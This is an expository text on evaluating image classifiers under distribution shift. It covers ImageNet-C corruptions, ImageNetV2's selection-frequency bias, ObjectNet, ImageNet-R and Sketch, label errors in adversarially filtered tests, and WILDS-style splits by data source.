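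When the object's size changed gradually, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps, or nearly five times in 30 steps. AlexNet did so at 23.5%, and ResNet-18's flip rate is the ratio of the two, 66%. A network can be less accurate than another under corruption but more stable. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mean flip rate (66.9% against 72.8%).

The flip rate doesn't depend on the correct label, so it can be measured on unlabelled images. But a model that predicts "toucan" for every image would get a perfect score, so the flip rate can only supplement a measure of accuracy.

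### Compression in the released files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every picture in the "Gaussian noise" set was compressed after the noise was added. One can also compute the corruptions in memory, just before passing each picture to the model, without saving a file.

Saving corrupted pictures as JPEGs can greatly change a network's accuracy, even though people can hardly see the difference. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 classifier on pictures with Gaussian noise. On Gaussian noise at level 5, it correctly classified 57% of pictures corrupted in memory and 10% of the released JPEGs.

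Compression affects comparisons between models just as seriously. Training on noise raised average accuracy across the five levels of Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% on images corrupted in memory, a gain of 27 points, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files, a gain of less than 4. The network had apparently learned to handle uncompressed noise, and compression changed the noise enough to undo most of the benefit.

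On their project page, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the released files because everyone then tests on identical pictures. Taori and colleagues treated the two versions of a corruption as separate tests. For a product, the better version is the one that matches how pictures get from the camera to the model. Phone pictures have usually been compressed, while an industrial camera may pass raw pixels straight to the classifier. A score is incomplete unless it is reported with the version used.

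### How much damage is too much

A corruption test assumes that an image's label is still correct after the image is corrupted, which is doubtful at the highest severity level. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test ways of steering a model's internal representations, leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object. This is sensible, but it means the average score cannot be compared with the usual average over all five levels.

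The level numbers are themselves a crude measure, since the same setting can affect two pictures differently. Brightening a dark photograph may make the object easier to see, while brightening a pale one may wash it out. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measure what the corruption does to each picture instead. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the visible information in the original picture survives, and define the visual change as

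$$\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\text{VIF}).$$

A $\Delta_v$ of 0 means no loss and 1 means complete loss. They draw corruption settings at random from a continuous range, plot accuracy against $\Delta_v$, fit a smooth decreasing curve and take the area under it. This area weights every degree of visual change equally, regardless of how many test images fall at each.

For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions that Shen and colleagues examined, the five fixed levels covered only 33% to 59% of the range of $\Delta_v$. The Gaussian noise set had almost no pictures with $\Delta_v$ below 0.5, so it barely tested mild noise. The limited coverage affected rankings, as two networks trained on stylized pictures swapped places when scored over the whole range.

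They also showed pictures with 14 kinds of corruption to 7,718 people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories. On Gaussian noise, none of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the whole range, but the three best did better than people once $\Delta_v$ exceeded 0.85. Those pictures still contained some information about the object, although most people could no longer recognize it at a glance. A model may therefore still be able to classify a picture that people can't, but the label is then a poor standard for a system meant to match human judgment.

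With human results available, people can replace AlexNet as the reference. Shen and colleagues define a score that equals 1 when the model is at least as accurate as people at every degree of change:

$$\text{HMRI}=1-\frac{A^{h>m}}{A^h}.$$

Here $A^h$ is the area under the human curve, and $A^{h>m}$ is the part of that area above the model's curve. Under this score, unlike a ratio of average errors, a model cannot offset weakness on mildly damaged images by beating humans on nearly unreadable ones. VIF suits changes to pixel values, such as noise and blur, but not geometric changes such as rotation. A developer with a smaller budget could show people a sample from each severity level and drop the levels at which people fail.

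### Training methods that resemble the test

Researchers can easily obey the rule against training on the test corruptions and still defeat its purpose. Many training methods alter the training images, which is called data augmentation. If the alterations resemble a test corruption, the model has effectively been trained on that corruption.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on pictures made by overlaying shifted, rotated or otherwise moved copies of an image. These networks did far better on motion blur than one trained on clean pictures. None of the training pictures had motion blur, but overlaid copies of a shifted image look much like it. Training with color changes brought no such gain.

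To measure the resemblance, they run pictures through a classifier before and after a transformation $t$. The average change in its last hidden layer, the network's internal description of the picture, serves as the transformation's position $f(t)$. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the closest of many sampled augmentations $a\in\mathbb A$ to the corruption's average position:

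$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb E[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

They use the closest sample rather than the average because a few similar training pictures are enough to keep a network's error low. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise.

Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks tended to make fewer errors when the augmentation was closer to the corruption. The measure worked poorly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

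This suggested that some improvements on ImageNet-C would not carry over to other kinds of damage. To check, they wrote 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least similar to those in ImageNet-C. The new set, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric waves and distortions like those of light through water. They chose the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on ImageNet-C̄ as on ImageNet-C. Without this step, a search for dissimilar corruptions would mostly have found very severe ones.

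The table shows the average error of ResNet-50 networks. AutoAugment uses an automatically chosen mix of transformations, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture. DeepAugment distorts pictures inside a neural network.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
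| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. The network for the combined method in the last row used different training settings, so its gains are less exact. The new corruptions do not seem harder in general, since five other networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error, and three of them did better on the new corruptions.

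ImageNet-C̄ has its own sampling problem, since it includes only ten types of corruption. Without the checkerboards and one kind of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Checkerboards are also not a common problem in photography. Training on noise still makes sense for a developer whose cameras produce noisy pictures, but the result undermines the broader claim that such a model is robust to corruption in general.

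An easier check is to leave out the group of corruptions that overlaps with the training. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) describes a ResNet-50 trained on noise that a second network had learned to make difficult. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 51.1%, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training. Without the noise corruptions, the figures were 47.7% and 42.3%. The gain falls from about 12 points to about 5 when only blur, weather and digital corruptions are counted, and the smaller gain is the better estimate of how much the method helps with unfamiliar corruptions.

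Mintun and colleagues argue for treating corruptions like any other data in machine learning, with a validation set whose corruptions do not resemble those in the test set. They consider the four original validation corruptions too similar to the test corruptions for this purpose. Speckle noise, for example, is a validation corruption, but the test set already includes other kinds of noise.

Recent papers use these four types inconsistently. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) averages accuracy over all 19 types, so the validation corruptions become part of the test. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, reverses the original roles. It trains "teacher" networks to withstand the 15 test types and tests the "student" networks on the other four. This is a legitimate test of robustness to new types, but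 an easy one if Mintun and colleagues are right about the resemblance. The huge collections of web images used to train some models may happen to contain similar corruptions, so newer test sets such as LAION-C use stranger distortions.

### Corruptions that take account of depth

ImageNet-C corrupts a photograph as if everything in it were the same distance from the camera. Its fog is as thick in front of a nearby dog as in front of the hills behind, although real fog obscures distant objects more. Its motion blur also smears the dog and the hills equally, while a real camera moving sideways would blur the dog more.

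Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of the scene or a full 3D model of it. Their fog follows the standard optical formula. If $R(x)$ is the clean picture at pixel $x$, $A$ the light scattered by the air and $d(x)$ the distance to the object, then

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

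The coefficient $\beta$ controls the thickness of the fog. With $\beta=0.1$ per meter, 61% of the light from an object 5 meters away reaches the camera, but only 5% of the light from one 30 meters away.

The program puts part of a picture out of focus by dividing the scene into layers by depth, blurring each according to its distance from the layer in focus, and recombining them. For motion blur, it turns the picture into a 3D point cloud, renders it from several positions along the camera's path, fills in the gaps and combines the views. With a labelled 3D model, it can also move the viewpoint until a plant hides part of a refrigerator. The 2D equivalent blanks out random patches instead.

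Kar and colleagues matched the severity of their corruptions to ImageNet-C's. Where both sets had a version of the same effect, they adjusted theirs until the average structural similarity (SSIM) between clean and corrupted images equaled ImageNet-C's at each severity level. A difference between scores on the two sets is then less likely to come from one set being more severe.

Ordinary photographs have no depth measurements, so for ImageNet, "3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" used a network that estimates depth from a single picture. On 1,280 corrupted pictures with known depth, a model's errors when the corruptions used estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors when they used true depth. The paper also compared its focus effects with those of Adobe After Effects, a professional video program, and found a correlation of 0.80 between a model's errors on the two.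 This result is encouraging, but After Effects blur is also artificial, so the comparison does not show that either matches a real lens.

On ImageNet, the flat and 3D versions gave broadly similar results but differed on some training methods. The noise-based method from the 2020 paper beat AugMix on the flat corruptions but only equalled it on the 3D ones. Kar and colleagues also measured how closely the errors of a model that estimates surface orientation correlated across corruptions. The average correlation was 0.30 between a flat and a 3D corruption and 0.32 between two flat ones, so by this measure a 3D corruption adds about as much new information as another flat type would. The main advantage of 3D corruptions is realism, which matters most for systems such as cars and robots that have to judge distance. Poor depth estimates limit that realism, and the 20 types are neither exhaustive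 nor balanced between kinds of damage.

### Suites for other tasks and specialized images

The original functions expected photographs of a fixed size. The *imagecorruptions* package on PyPI, which grew out of work on object detection, extends them to images of any size and shape and to grayscale. Detection and segmentation also need more care with labels. A detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model assigns every pixel to a category. Noise leaves the boxes and pixel labels correct, but an elastic distortion moves parts of the object, so the program has to move the labels with them.

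Corruption suites for these tasks are now large. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 trained segmentation models on 15 two-dimensional corruptions and 61 detection methods on 25 corruptions, and it also tests both groups with adversarial attacks. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) uses such results to examine whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones in segmentation.

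A general list of corruptions may also be wrong for specialized images. For example, a microscope image can be out of focus, but snow is irrelevant to it. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces DeepBench, a tool that selects corruptions and their settings for each field. DeepBench reports mCE against a reference model the user chooses, and balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. It also reports how often a corruption changes the predicted label.

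*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) replaces average accuracy with probabilistic robustness, roughly the chance that a prediction stays correct under random disturbances. It applies six corruptions to PathMNIST, a collection of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. A ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly but scored substantially lower on probabilistic robustness. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust, and the results varied with the type of corruption. A laboratory that chose between the two by clean accuracy could end up with the model that is less robust to its microscope's most common fault.

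## Building a test from newly collected images

New photographs differ from the training data in ways nobody planned, whereas corruption programs produce only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to include. But new photographs come without reliable labels, and the people selecting them can easily choose harder pictures than they intended. The best-known tests of this kind are for classifiers already trained on ImageNet, so they consist of test images only.

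### From pictures to a scored test

The builders first decide what should change. ImageNetV2 was meant to differ from ImageNet only in the individual pictures. ObjectNet changed how people photographed the objects, and ImageNet-R replaced ordinary photographs with art, toys and other renditions.

The pictures must also match the label set. An ImageNet classifier always outputs one of its 1,000 categories, so it misclassifies any picture of something else. Many tests cover only some of these categories, and their baseline must be computed on the same ones. For example, ImageNet-R covers 200 categories. A ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of the full ImageNet validation set, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error of only 7.9% on the validation images from those categories. Its error on ImageNet-R was 63.9%. Accuracy therefore drops by 56 points, whereas a comparison with the full validation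 set would have shown a drop of about 40.

Next, builders have people check the labels, often workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker sees a grid of pictures and the name of a category, and selects the pictures that belong to it. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency.

Finally, people should take the test on both the old and the new pictures. If their accuracy falls as much as the models' does, the new pictures may be harder or have worse labels. If only the models do worse, the drop is better evidence of a weakness in the models.

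### ImageNetV2: the original procedure repeated

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether researchers had inflated their scores by selecting models on the same test images for years. A new test set from the same source would reveal any inflation.

They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's and had at least ten workers judge each one, following the original instructions closely. The grids shown to workers also contained some original validation images, which gave an estimate of how selection frequencies were distributed within each category. They then drew ten new pictures per category to match that distribution. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range. After a manual check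 for wrong labels, they had 10,000 images.

Most models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new images. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random sampling error is only about one point with 10,000 images, which is too small to explain the drop. Overfitting to the old test images probably didn't cause it either, because newer models had the most opportunity to overfit but lost slightly less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

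They also built two other versions from the same candidates, and these show how much the choice of pictures matters:

| Version | How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
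| TopImages | The ten most often selected per category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

ImageNetV2 has three versions, and the name usually refers to the first. All three contain manually checked Flickr pictures that most workers accepted, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. That difference is about as large as the accuracy range of the neural networks Recht and colleagues tested, excluding AlexNet and a few with similar accuracy. A claim about accuracy on ImageNetV2 should therefore name the version.

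### How noisy matching made the pictures harder

The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched version looked slightly easier, if anything. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why this comparison was misleading. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture, and the errors in that estimate do not cancel out when researchers use it to choose pictures.

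An invented example shows the problem. Suppose every picture is either clear, with a true selection frequency of 90%, or unclear, with a true selection frequency of 60%. Clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet, which people have already filtered, but only 20% of the new candidates from Flickr. Among the ImageNet pictures that eight of ten workers selected, about 86% are clear, and the average true frequency is also about 86%. Among the Flickr pictures that eight of ten workers selected, only about 29% are clear, and the average true frequency is about 69%. Matching the two groups on measured frequency therefore leaves the Flickr pictures with a lower true frequency.

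In general, if $s$ is a picture's true selection frequency and $\hat s$ the measured one, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_i(s\mid \hat s)=\frac{p_i(s)\,p(\hat s\mid s)}{p_i(\hat s)},$$

where $i$ is the source of the picture. The result depends on $p_i(s)$, the distribution of true frequencies in that source, so the same reading means different things for ImageNet and Flickr. Engstrom and colleagues worked out the consequences for a simple case in which both distributions are beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If Flickr's has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, ImageNet's has $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$, and $n$ workers judge each picture, the matched test set has the distribution

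$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the new test set's distribution is 71% ImageNet's and 29% that of the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the unfiltered candidates' share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both figures were higher than in the first experiment, perhaps because the workers were better paid and screened, but ImageNetV2's was now clearly lower than ImageNet's. They also found evidence in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

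They then estimated how large the drop would be if ImageNetV2 had ImageNet's true selection frequencies. Reweighting the pictures by the 40-worker readings reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but these readings are noisy too, so some bias remained. The jackknife, a standard correction that leaves out one worker at a time to estimate the effect of having a limited number of workers, reduced it to 4.6. Their final estimate, from a statistical model of the true frequencies, was 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

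The exact figure depends on the form of that model, although Engstrom and colleagues found that changing the number of parameters made little difference. They also name two biases they did not correct, and correcting either would probably make the remainder smaller. The first is that some workers select pictures more readily than others, whatever the picture. The second is that two groups of workers, years apart, approved ImageNet's pictures, while only the later group approved the new ones. After the correction they did make, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet corresponded to 1.01 points on ImageNetV2, with a margin of 0.09, so the apparent advantage of newer models was no longer clear either.

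Given the correction, most of the 11.7-point drop is not evidence that models fail on new pictures as clear as the old ones. Models do score lower on pictures that fewer people recognize at a glance, so a developer whose users send such pictures should still expect lower accuracy.

Researchers can check for this bias when matching a new test to an old one by holding back some of the workers' judgments. Engstrom and colleagues matched pictures using five judgments each, which overestimated the average selection frequency by 2 to 3 points compared with the held-back judgments.

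### Several right answers, and what people score

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite this estimate without disputing it, but propose another explanation for the drop. Many pictures show objects from several ImageNet categories, and top-1 accuracy counts only one category as correct. In the labels they used, about 48% of ImageNetV2 pictures had more than one valid answer, compared with 16% for ImageNet. When they accepted any valid answer, the drop across 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and it was below one point for 78 of the models. They conclude that the reported drop is largely due to the scoring.

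That conclusion is probably too strong, because the two sets of labels came from different relabelling projects. Volkov and colleagues found multiple labels on 33.3% of the ImageNet validation images, about twice the share that Anzaku and colleagues assume. If the ImageNetV2 project recorded more of the objects in each picture, models would have more ways to be right on ImageNetV2, and the gap would shrink because of the labelling alone.

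Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, avoided this problem by having the same people relabel pictures from both sets. Over three months, three of them reviewed every answer that 72 models had given for about 40,000 pictures and marked each as right or wrong. When any right answer was accepted, all the models still lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, so multiple labels explain part of the drop, but far from all of it. This part may overlap with the effect of selection frequency, since workers may be less likely to select a picture in which the named object is one of many.

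Five people, all authors of the study, then labelled 1,000 pictures from each set, without knowing which set a picture came from.

| | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes, the best model | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
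| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

With 1,000 pictures per set, a true drop of about two points in a person's accuracy could go undetected, but the models' drops are clearly larger than that. A, B and C had reviewed the same pictures during the relabelling and might have remembered some, although they did not look at the data for six months afterwards. D and E had never seen the pictures and did just as well.

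These people had trained on other ImageNet pictures and written a guide to 431 of the categories, and they could look at 100 example pictures of each category as they worked. They took a median of 26 seconds per picture. Most of their remaining difficulty was with animals, especially the 118 breeds of dog. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person was right on 99.8% of the ImageNetV2 pictures and the best model on 89.1%.

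The human scores are consistent with the findings of Engstrom and colleagues. A worker looking quickly through a grid of 48 pictures may pass over one that a trained person can identify in half a minute. ImageNetV2 can therefore be harder than the original test set for hurried workers and models without being harder for careful experts. So reports of a human baseline should state the time, training and reference material that people had.

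### ObjectNet: photographs taken to order

People who post pictures online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. A model can learn those habits along with the object. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to remove these habits by having Mechanical Turk workers photograph objects in their own homes.

Each worker chose an available object from a short list. The program then randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. An animation on the worker's phone showed a box turning into the required position, and the box's outline stayed on the screen while the worker lined up the object. Workers never saw an example of the object, because that might have led them to choose similar-looking ones.

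Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs that 5,982 workers submitted. Workers who didn't have an object often photographed a picture of it on a screen, and these photographs made up 23% of the submissions. The final set covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which match ImageNet categories. The license forbids training on the pictures, and each has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove just before use. The border makes it easier to tell whether a picture is in someone's training data.

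The six models tested, from AlexNet to PNASNet, scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the same categories of ImageNet. In a preliminary check, seven people who were asked which objects were present answered correctly about 95% of the time. That question is easier than choosing the one label on record, so the human figure is not directly comparable with the models' scores.

To find the cause of the drop, Barbu and colleagues compared a ResNet-152's accuracy across conditions. For each kind of object, they ranked the rooms, camera angles and rotations from best to worst, then averaged over all objects. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for camera angle. These gaps are probably too large, because a ranking based on measured accuracy partly reflects chance. Each kind of object has only about 40 pictures per room, so chance alone would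 produce a gap of more than ten points between the best and worst of four rooms. The same problem affects their finding that accuracy mostly recovers when they keep only the best conditions. A fairer method would choose the best conditions using half of the pictures and measure accuracy on the other half.

They also retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on some ObjectNet pictures, a single exception to their rule against training on the dataset. Its accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per category, and to 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per category had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. The difficulty is therefore more than an unfamiliar style of photograph that a model can quickly adapt to, at least by retraining its last layer.

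Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected to the scoring. ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects, but only one is labelled. Borji drew a box around that object and gave the models only the cropped area, which raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Borji's starting scores were lower than those Barbu and colleagues reported, however, so the gain over the published results was only 10 to 15 points. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) repeats the comparison and estimates that even a 25-point gain on the best published results would not close the gap with ImageNet.

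The problem lies more in how the test treats a label than in wrong labels. A model that answers "desk" for a photograph of a mug on a desk has correctly identified an object in the picture. Cropping also has drawbacks, because it removes context that may help and shows where the object is. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet images to the largest object, the accuracy of the four image-only models they tested fell by about 9 to 11 points. Cropping raised accuracy on ObjectNet, which suggests that surrounding objects are a real part of the difficulty there. A builder can avoid the ambiguity by recording every object in the picture that belongs to the label set and accepting any of them, or by marking the intended one.

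### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: the same objects in other forms

ImageNet's workers had instructions to leave out drawings and paintings. Hendrycks and colleagues built a test from what those instructions excluded, called ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, sculptures, plush toys and other renditions. They collected the pictures mainly from Flickr, with searches that combined a category name with a word such as "cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students then checked them again. Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-R to compare training methods, including data augmentation.

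ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 categories with about 50 pictures each. Haohan Wang and colleagues released it in 2019. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the category name, kept the black-and-white results and removed irrelevant pictures by hand. When a category had fewer than 50 pictures left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50, so a small part of this natural test is artificial. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs classified about 12% of the sketches correctly.

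A sketch has no color and little texture, so a model that recognizes a leopard by its spots may fail. ImageNet-R is more varied, and its average score combines renditions as different as a detailed sculpture and a few embroidered lines. A builder who records the type of each rendition can report a score for each type.

The exclusion of art from ImageNet was also incomplete. Among the validation images with a single label, Volkov and colleagues found 410 whose object was a toy, drawing or other imitation. EfficientNetV2, an image classifier trained with supervision, was 9.8 points less accurate on these than on single-label images overall. For three general-purpose models that handle both text and images, the drop was 1.3 to 2.3 points. These 410 images went through the same collection process as the rest of ImageNet, so they differ from it in fewer other ways than ImageNet-R's images do and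 provide a small check on that test.

### Neighboring video frames

Nearby frames in a video are natural pictures that differ only slightly from one another. In 2019, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues used such frames to build two tests, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. They took a labelled frame from each video along with up to ten frames before and after it, and reviewers removed any that no longer looked similar to the labelled frame.

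A model gets credit for a video only if it is right on every remaining frame. If $x_{i,0}$ is the central frame of video $i$, $x_{i,j}$ the frame $j$ steps away and $y_i$ the label, then the score, called pm-$k$ accuracy for "plus or minus $k$ frames", is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{|j|\le k}\;\mathbf 1\big[f(x_{i,j})=y_i\big].$$

The median model's pm-$k$ accuracy was 16 points lower than its accuracy on the central frames alone in the first test, and 10 points lower in the second. Unlike the flip rate for ImageNet-P, pm-$k$ accuracy uses the correct label.

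The score is a worst case over a small set of real pictures, so it depends on the number of frames. If a model is right on 95% of frames and its errors are independent, it would be right on all 21 frames only 34% of the time. Errors on neighboring frames usually occur together, so the actual loss is much smaller, but a wider window can never raise the score. Results are comparable only if $k$ is the same. For a product that averages its answers over a second of video, ordinary accuracy across all the frames may be more relevant.

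### Finding wrong labels

All these collections inherit ImageNet's categories, some of which overlap or have misleading names. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels in the newer tests are wrong as a result, without relabelling the images. They took the images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. They had corrected labels for ImageNet, so they could measure how often the shared answer was wrong there. In the newer tests, the shared answer disagreed with the official label more often than that, and they attributed the excess to wrong labels.

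For ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the two models gave the same answer for 3,541 pictures. That answer differed from the label for 14.80% of these, compared with an expected error of 2.57%. The difference of 12.23 percentage points amounts to 433 pictures.

| Test | Pictures examined | Estimated minimum of wrong labels | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
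| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |

These are minimums because the method ignores pictures on which the models disagree. But it also assumes that when two models agree, they are wrong no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet. That is doubtful for tests designed to be difficult, where both models may make the same mistake. The method is better for choosing pictures for people to recheck than for producing a final count.

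### Keeping only the pictures that a model gets wrong

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 web photographs from 200 ImageNet categories that ResNet-50 classifiers misclassified and that people then selected as clear pictures of a single object. This method, called adversarial filtering, quickly produces a difficult test from unaltered photographs, but the scores depend on the model that did the filtering.

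Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, however much they differed on ImageNet. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 on ImageNet-A. A developer who saw only the stronger models' results might think that a slightly better model had become far more robust, when much of the gain comes from moving away from a score that the filter had forced close to zero.

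The filter also favors models that make different mistakes from the ResNet-50, which puts closely related networks at a disadvantage. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures, the ResNet-50 gets 240 wrong and two other models each get 200 wrong. All 200 of the first model's errors are among the 240, but only 100 of the second's are. On the 240 pictures that the filter keeps, the first model scores 17% and the second 58%, although they are equally accurate on the full set.

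Filtering has another side effect, because a model also appears to fail when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied such filters to the ImageNet validation set and used Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels to see what remained. If $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels before filtering, $f$ the share of all pictures that the filter keeps and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled pictures that it keeps, then the share of wrong labels afterwards is

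$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

About 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. A filter that kept only the pictures one ResNet-50 misclassified retained a quarter of the set, and 28% of those had wrong labels. By the formula, it kept about 63% of the wrongly labelled pictures and about 20% of the others. When all 66 classifiers had to fail, only 1,892 pictures remained, and 61% of those with a settled label had been labelled wrongly. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no model could name, which is what such a filter is meant to find.

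The released ImageNet-A does not seem to have this problem. One annotator, who could not see the official labels, found about 10% of them wrong (margin 5% to 16%), which is no worse than ImageNet's error rate. Guo applied ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet pictures from the same 200 categories, but did not then select pictures manually, and 24.1% of the remaining labels were wrong. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different pictures, but ImageNet-A's manual selection probably removed many errors.

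ImageNet-Hard had worse labels. Its builders collected pictures that CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. They then removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels. Guo still found that 32% of the pictures ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the answers for this part of the test changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places. The ranking was therefore fairly sound, but an answer marked wrong on one of these pictures is often poor evidence of a weakness in the model.

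Requiring more models to fail on a picture before keeping it makes a test less dependent on any one model, but it also raises the share of wrong labels. Guo recommends that builders first run their filter on pictures with corrected labels and publish the label error rate among those it keeps. They can also set aside a random sample of the pictures before filtering. A new model's score on that sample estimates its score on the whole collection, and builders can use the filtered pictures to study particular failures.

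## Building a test from recorded environments and populations

Many organizations already have labelled data with a recorded source for each example, such as the hospital, camera, country or year. They can build a natural test from this data by training a model on some sources and testing it on others. Interpreting the score is harder, because the test sources may be difficult for any model, even one trained on them.

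The best-known tests of this kind are the ten datasets in WILDS, which Koh and colleagues selected by three criteria. Standard models had to perform much worse under the shift. The task, score and split had to reflect a real application. The training data had to cover several domains and label each example with its domain, since a model trained on images from a single hospital cannot learn how hospitals differ.

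### Splitting the data by source

One of the ten, iWildCam, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. The model has to identify the species in each photograph or label it empty. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. If they had shuffled the photographs instead, most cameras would have had photographs in both the training and test sets, and a model could have scored well by learning which animals appear at each camera. The cameras also shoot in bursts of nearly identical pictures, so each burst had to stay in one part of the split. For an in-distribution comparison, the researchers held back pictures that the training cameras took on other days.

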